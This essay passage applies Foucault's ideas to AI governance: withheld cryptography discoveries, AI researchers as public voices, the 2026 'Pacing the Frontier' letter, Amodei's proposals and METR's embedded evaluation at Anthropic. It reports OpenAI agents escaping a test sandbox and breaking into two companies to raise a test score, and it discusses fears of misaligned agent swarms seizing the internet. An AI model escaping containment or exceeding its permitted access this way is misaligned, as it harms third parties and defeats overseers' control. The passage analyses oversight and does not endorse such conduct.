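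The guidance alone is weak evidence, because it lists methods that the NSA's existing rules did not approve anyway. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that nothing public favoured any one explanation. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told organisations to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk.

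Even "broken" is ambiguous because, as Schneier points out, cryptographers use the word for any method that is weaker than it should be. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. A discovery can therefore be valid and important without yet putting anyone's bank account at risk.

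Britain confirmed the finding on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA when asked who had made it. The confirmation is independent only if British mathematicians checked the work themselves.

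Investors reacted before they had details. Bitcoin relies on an elliptic curve of the same size as P-256, and its price fell almost 14% that Thursday before recovering part of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). The warning was probably not the only cause. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) reports that the price was already falling after a $6.3 billion breach of the exchange Binance.

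The five parts of a regime of truth show how differently people came to accept the two sets of results.

| Part | Papers of 30 November | Withheld discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Type of statement | Mathematical papers | Official statements and press briefings |
| Mechanism for telling true from false | Other cryptographers look for errors | Officials with secret access vouch for the result |
| What follows | No emergency, because the attack is impractical | Faster replacement of encryption |
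| Valued technique | Proof | Confidential disclosure and classified briefing |
| Who can speak with authority | Anyone who can follow the mathematics | The labs, the security agencies and those they brief |

The penalties also differ. A cryptographer who criticised the published papers risked only being wrong. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the secret results have promised not to discuss them and could lose access to further information if they do. NIST, responsible for the civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms.

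That left the NSA as the main source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. Soghoian recalls that it has secretly put backdoors into encryption standards, and he asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. Its advice may even count in its favour in this case, because an agency that wanted to keep reading other people's messages would not normally tell them to change their encryption.

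The discoveries are very probably real. Two rival labs reported them separately, and both are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Companies rarely take on that much work for show. The seriousness of the weaknesses is much harder to judge. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, which doesn't suggest an emergency.

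Secrecy is justified because a published method would help attackers before most systems had changed, but a secret claim can still be made easier to check. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check an attack like this by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. A lab could also keep the code secret, let strangers send it public keys, and reply with the matching private keys.

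That would work only for an attack fast enough to carry out. For a partial weakening, independent experts would have to see the proof. The labs could still publish a hash of their papers now. This short digital fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but once the papers came out, anyone could use it to confirm that the labs had not altered them since December.

### Politics, access and membership

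Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek show why critics worry about political direction. Even the agencies' cryptography statement opens with praise for American leadership in "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. The best reply is that CAISI still publishes results that don't simply support a political message. According to NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro only about eight months behind the leading American models.

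Meanwhile, politicians have changed their message. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited "near-frontier performance" as one reason American businesses were adopting Chinese models. The same tests can support speeches about Chinese weakness or a Chinese threat, which suggests that politics affects how the scores are used more than the scores themselves. Politics probably has more influence over which models get a public report than over their scores. CAISI's most prominent reports examine Chinese models, so a reader of official documents may learn more about DeepSeek's faults than about OpenAI's.

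Voluntary access is a more serious weakness. Neither institute can force a lab to hand over an unreleased model, and a lab has least reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result. Defenders can answer that labs want the institutes' secret knowledge and an official result to cite, and that a refusal would look suspicious. These incentives have worked so far with some large American labs, but they don't protect the public from a company that doesn't care how a refusal looks.

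The institutes and agencies also depend on the labs for evidence. The American agencies concluded "in consultation with these technology companies", which had made the cryptography discoveries, that the discoveries posed no immediate threat. This dependence matters less in cryptography, because the NSA has employed mathematicians to break codes for decades and can check a proof without help. Governments have no comparable experience of judging whether a model would deceive its supervisors, so an official endorsement of a claim about deception adds much less to what the lab has already said.

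About 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed the international report, but most of its writers come from universities and AI policy organisations. The writing team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues reply that a narrower report can be more rigorous, and that a separate United Nations scientific panel can deal with wider concerns. This division of work is sensible as long as governments read both.

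On 30 November 2026 the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a wider agreement on human control of AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A statement of principles would not oblige any lab to give outsiders access, but the G20 includes both the United States and China, as well as governments that have no frontier lab to protect. If the compact let experts from India or Brazil, for example, examine a finding like the one in December, they could confirm or dispute it themselves instead of relying on the NSA.

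## AI researchers as specific intellectuals

Some of the loudest calls for outside checks on AI come from people who helped build it. Foucault expected something of the kind in 1976, when he listed the "computer expert" among the specialists who would have to accept political responsibilities whether they wanted them or not. He thought their role would become more important as a result.

But warnings about AI tend to go beyond the subjects on which the speaker's position and knowledge give her authority. A researcher may begin her argument with how neural networks learn and end it with the survival of humanity, and her expertise may cover the first subject much better than the second.

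### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, for decades when most of his field had given up on them. He joined Google part-time in 2013 and left in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

One of Hinton's arguments comes from his own research. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. Developers can train a thousand copies of one model on different material and then combine the changes in their weights, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be a better kind than ours. Few people are better qualified than he is to judge whether combining the changes works.

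In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10–20%. That estimate also depends on what such systems would try to do and how governments would respond, and his research gives him no special authority on governments. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. He had a good idea of where the software was heading but misjudged what radiologists' work involves.

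Hinton could speak more freely after he left Google, but he could no longer see the company's unreleased models. He now relies mostly on his reputation, as Zola did, although Hinton earned his through scientific research.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, has kept a university post in Montreal. Governments also appointed him chair of the International AI Safety Report, a role in which he has to set out several possible futures without choosing between them. He has been much blunter as a private citizen. In October 2025 he and Hinton signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and several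 religious leaders.

The signatories of that statement speak for humanity, as universal intellectuals did. A bishop is as qualified to sign it as a physicist, because whether the public should have a veto over a technology is not a technical question. Bengio's position as chair of the report makes his signature more newsworthy, but a minister who dislikes the report could cite that signature as evidence that he had already made up his mind.

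### Gebru and the harms of existing systems

The claims in Timnit Gebru's best-known work are much easier to check. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Anyone with a suitable set of photographs could repeat the test, and the companies could fix the fault.

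Gebru later co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they pick up from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and that December the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

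Of the AI researchers discussed here, Timnit Gebru comes closest to Foucault's description of Oppenheimer as someone the powerful pursued for what he knew, although her conflict was with her employer and did not involve a government. Google objected to a research paper she co-wrote about the kind of product it was building. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that concerns like hers were not as existentially serious as his own.

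Gebru and her co-authors had rejected that ranking some weeks earlier, when they answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of future machine minds diverts attention from harms companies are causing now. The quarrel is partly about whose knowledge counts. Someone jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match knows something about AI that a Nobel laureate may not, but people debating extinction have no reason to consult her.

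The research institute that Gebru founded in 2021 has tried to act on this by helping to run the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label data and moderate content for AI companies investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. The method resembles that of the Prisons Information Group, and Spivak's objection applies to it too, because academics still choose whom to invite. But unlike a survey of experts, the inquiry treats the workers as researchers.

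### The July 2026 letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in response. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

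Mowshowitz reproduces most of the short statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement asks for the means to slow development but does not yet demand that anyone use them.

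By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signatories are in a strong position to judge, since they can see how much of their own work AI now does. But the statement gives no figures and describes no incident, so readers have to rely on the authority of those who signed it. This makes the anonymous signatures odd, because they add to the count but carry little of that authority. The nearly a quarter of signatories who withheld their names may have been afraid of something, or may just dislike attention.

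The letter's signatories had little reason to fear their employers' disapproval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI issued a statement agreeing that the world may at some point need to pace AI. An earlier letter in 2026 was closer to the local struggles Foucault had in mind. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged those two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. They were asking their own employers to turn down work, which could cost the companies money.

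Foucault warned that the parties or unions in charge of a local struggle might manipulate the specialists involved. In the AI industry, companies are more likely to do this. A lab can point to its employees' letter as proof of its good intentions, and because the letter asks only Washington to act, signing it commits the lab to nothing. The employees may still be sincere, and may have thought that only a request their bosses could support had a chance.

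Foucault's other main worry was that specific intellectuals would be isolated. The letter has been less isolated than the French prison campaign was. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These legislators hold power that the experts lack, but they and the employees each asked someone else to act first.

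### Amodei's two essays

Amodei trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and helped found Anthropic. In September 2026 he published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

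That is a claim about everyone's safety from a man who can see evidence that others cannot. It is also hard to refute, because if no such attack has happened by September 2027, he can answer that he only said one might be possible, or that the precautions worked.

His position differs from Hinton's in that he can act on his warning. Foucault's phrase for the modern expert, a "strategist of life and death", fits a chief executive who decides when to train a new model better than it fits most scientists. In November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles:

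1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely.
5. Government and industry must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

The same essay defends Anthropic's existence. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one careful company shows that good practices are possible and competition pushes the others to copy them. To encourage this, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually take an interest in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field.

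Amodei gives Anthropic roughly the role that Marxists gave the working class, since he argues that its success makes everybody safer. The recruiting story is some evidence for this, but it comes from Amodei, who has the most reason to believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever she thinks the company wants to hear. His larger objection is that a company racing to build superintelligence makes the others race too, and that the "top" it pulls them towards is still far from safe.

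Anthropic has given up little so far. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the delay could grow over time. Amodei suggests that the law require a delay of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

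In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks this 14-day wait hardly counts. He had already compared the September plan to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after reading the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would lead to a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei can reply that he called the wait a first small step, and that his proposed law would stretch the total to between 12 and 18 months over the same six generations. Neither man can say how long it would take to make such models safe, so their dispute is about what to do when nobody knows.

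### How far the atomic comparison goes

Like the atomic scientists, these researchers have knowledge that few others share and describe a danger that would affect every country. Foucault thought this combination allowed Oppenheimer to speak both as a specialist and for everyone, and it allows Hinton and Amodei to do the same.

Atomic scientists and AI researchers have very different employers. In July 1945 some 70 scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the bomb project signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached Truman, and the government kept it secret for years. The AI employees put their letter on a website, and it made headlines the next day. The government could silence Oppenheimer's advice by cancelling his clearance, while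 a lab can use gentler means, such as a confidentiality agreement or the prospect of a promotion.

An AI company also has shares to offer. Los Alamos paid salaries, and no physicist there grew richer when the bomb worked. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the rule after the report. Shares can also bias people without any threat, because an employee whose savings depend on the next model has a reason to believe it is safe enough to sell. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens their personal financial motive, though they may still want very much to beat their competitors.

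The comparison with atomic physicists is weakest on the danger itself. After Hiroshima, physicists argued bitterly about what to do with nuclear weapons, but none of them doubted that the weapons could destroy a city. AI researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 on a five-point scale of agreement with the second statement and safety researchers averaged 1.57, though only a handful of safety researchers took part. LeCun, who shared a prize with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of work, thinks the danger of extinction is close to zero.

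It may be fairer to compare AI researchers with the physicists of 1939, when no bomb existed. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi thought there was a "remote possibility" of a nuclear chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi built the first working reactor three years later. People who worry about AI like this story because the alarming guess was right, and alarming guesses that came to nothing are rarely retold. But the story does show that experts normally disagree before the decisive experiment. Physicists could safely test a chain reaction in a squash court, but nobody knows how to run an equally safe experiment on a superintelligence that might escape control.

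### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The worry here is that established labs will write rules that they can easily afford to follow and newcomers cannot. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports with approval another argument that Sacks made in September. He asked why these companies need Washington's permission to slow down if they think they are moving too fast.

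The accusation also comes from outside the right. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but warns against leaving Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Parts of Amodei's programme would plainly help his company. He wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China, and Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on rivals that use the output of others' models to train their own on an industrial scale. A rule that slowed all the leading companies equally would also tend to keep them in the lead. Investors did not seem alarmed by the November essay. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's price is poor evidence of what investors thought.

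Other parts don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can be stricter, and he argues that a company that has followed the rules should still be liable if it carelessly causes harm. An industry that had captured its regulator would ask for one weak national rule and a shield against lawsuits, which would benefit it far more than a set of forms. The speed limit would also restrict whichever company has the most advanced model, which has often been Anthropic, while its rivals caught up.

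A company can slow itself down without permission, and Anthropic has now done so a little, so Sacks's question is better put to a lab that has done nothing. But a company cannot lawfully arrange for its competitors to slow down too, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks very much like a cartel. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason.

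When people dismissed specialists for serving the state or capital, Foucault replied that this service showed how strategic the specialists' position was. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' responsibility. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if developers are responsible for safety, their warnings are the ones we would most want to hear, and it makes little sense to discount them because they come from developers. Amodei's interest is a good reason to rewrite his bill, which Noah's position allows for, but it is no evidence either way about whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

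So far Sacks's side has been more successful in Washington. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes an unfriendly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Most of Amodei's plan concerns what companies may do with their models, but Foucault thought the essential problem for an intellectual was whether it is possible to change the way a society produces truth. A speed limit does little about that. Placing outside evaluators in the labs might do more, and Anthropic has already begun to do so. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession in September that his company's long reports have a basic weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

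Evaluators who work inside a company can also examine a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become such an evaluator. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and set out the standard of independence Anthropic expects, which includes owning no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions.

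The arrangement soon gave METR information that no outsider could have found. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up research by a large amount, but put the speed-up below the doubling for which the company tests. METR had read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate there was just under two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97.

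METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement left out a doubt that the company had recorded in private. The omission did not make the statement false, but it made the threshold look further away. This is one of the few direct comparisons available between what a lab records internally and what it tells the public, and in this case the public version was more reassuring.

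So besides changing which claim won, the evaluators gave someone outside the company a way to compare its private and public statements. How much this helps everyone else depends on what the evaluators can pass on. In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, mainly because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Parliament therefore has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but it still cannot check the removed evidence itself.

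Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR's assessment of Anthropic is even an improvement. METR shares a research centre with some lab employees and admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to turn down an audit. METR also has few staff, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the whole assessment at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges is right about access and staffing, but the criticism of METR's independence is harder to reconcile with the result, since METR published a finding that Anthropic had left out.

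Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have a legal right to see the books and can order a bank to change its conduct, but they must keep most of what they learn confidential. METR is free to publish its conclusions but has no power to insist on anything. A law could give evaluators both the supervisors' powers and METR's freedom to publish, let a public body choose the evaluators, and allow a parliamentary committee to read the removed evidence in private.

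Legal protections for employees might matter as much. California's SB 53 already bars retaliation against some safety staff who report a serious danger. A researcher with such protection can speak while she still has her job and access, instead of giving them up to speak freely, as Hinton did.

Somebody still has to decide what the evaluators look for. METR went to Anthropic to study how fast AI was improving AI. It did not go to study how the company's contractors treat the people who label its data, or whether the model serves some users worse than others, and Amodei's five principles would not require anyone to examine either question.
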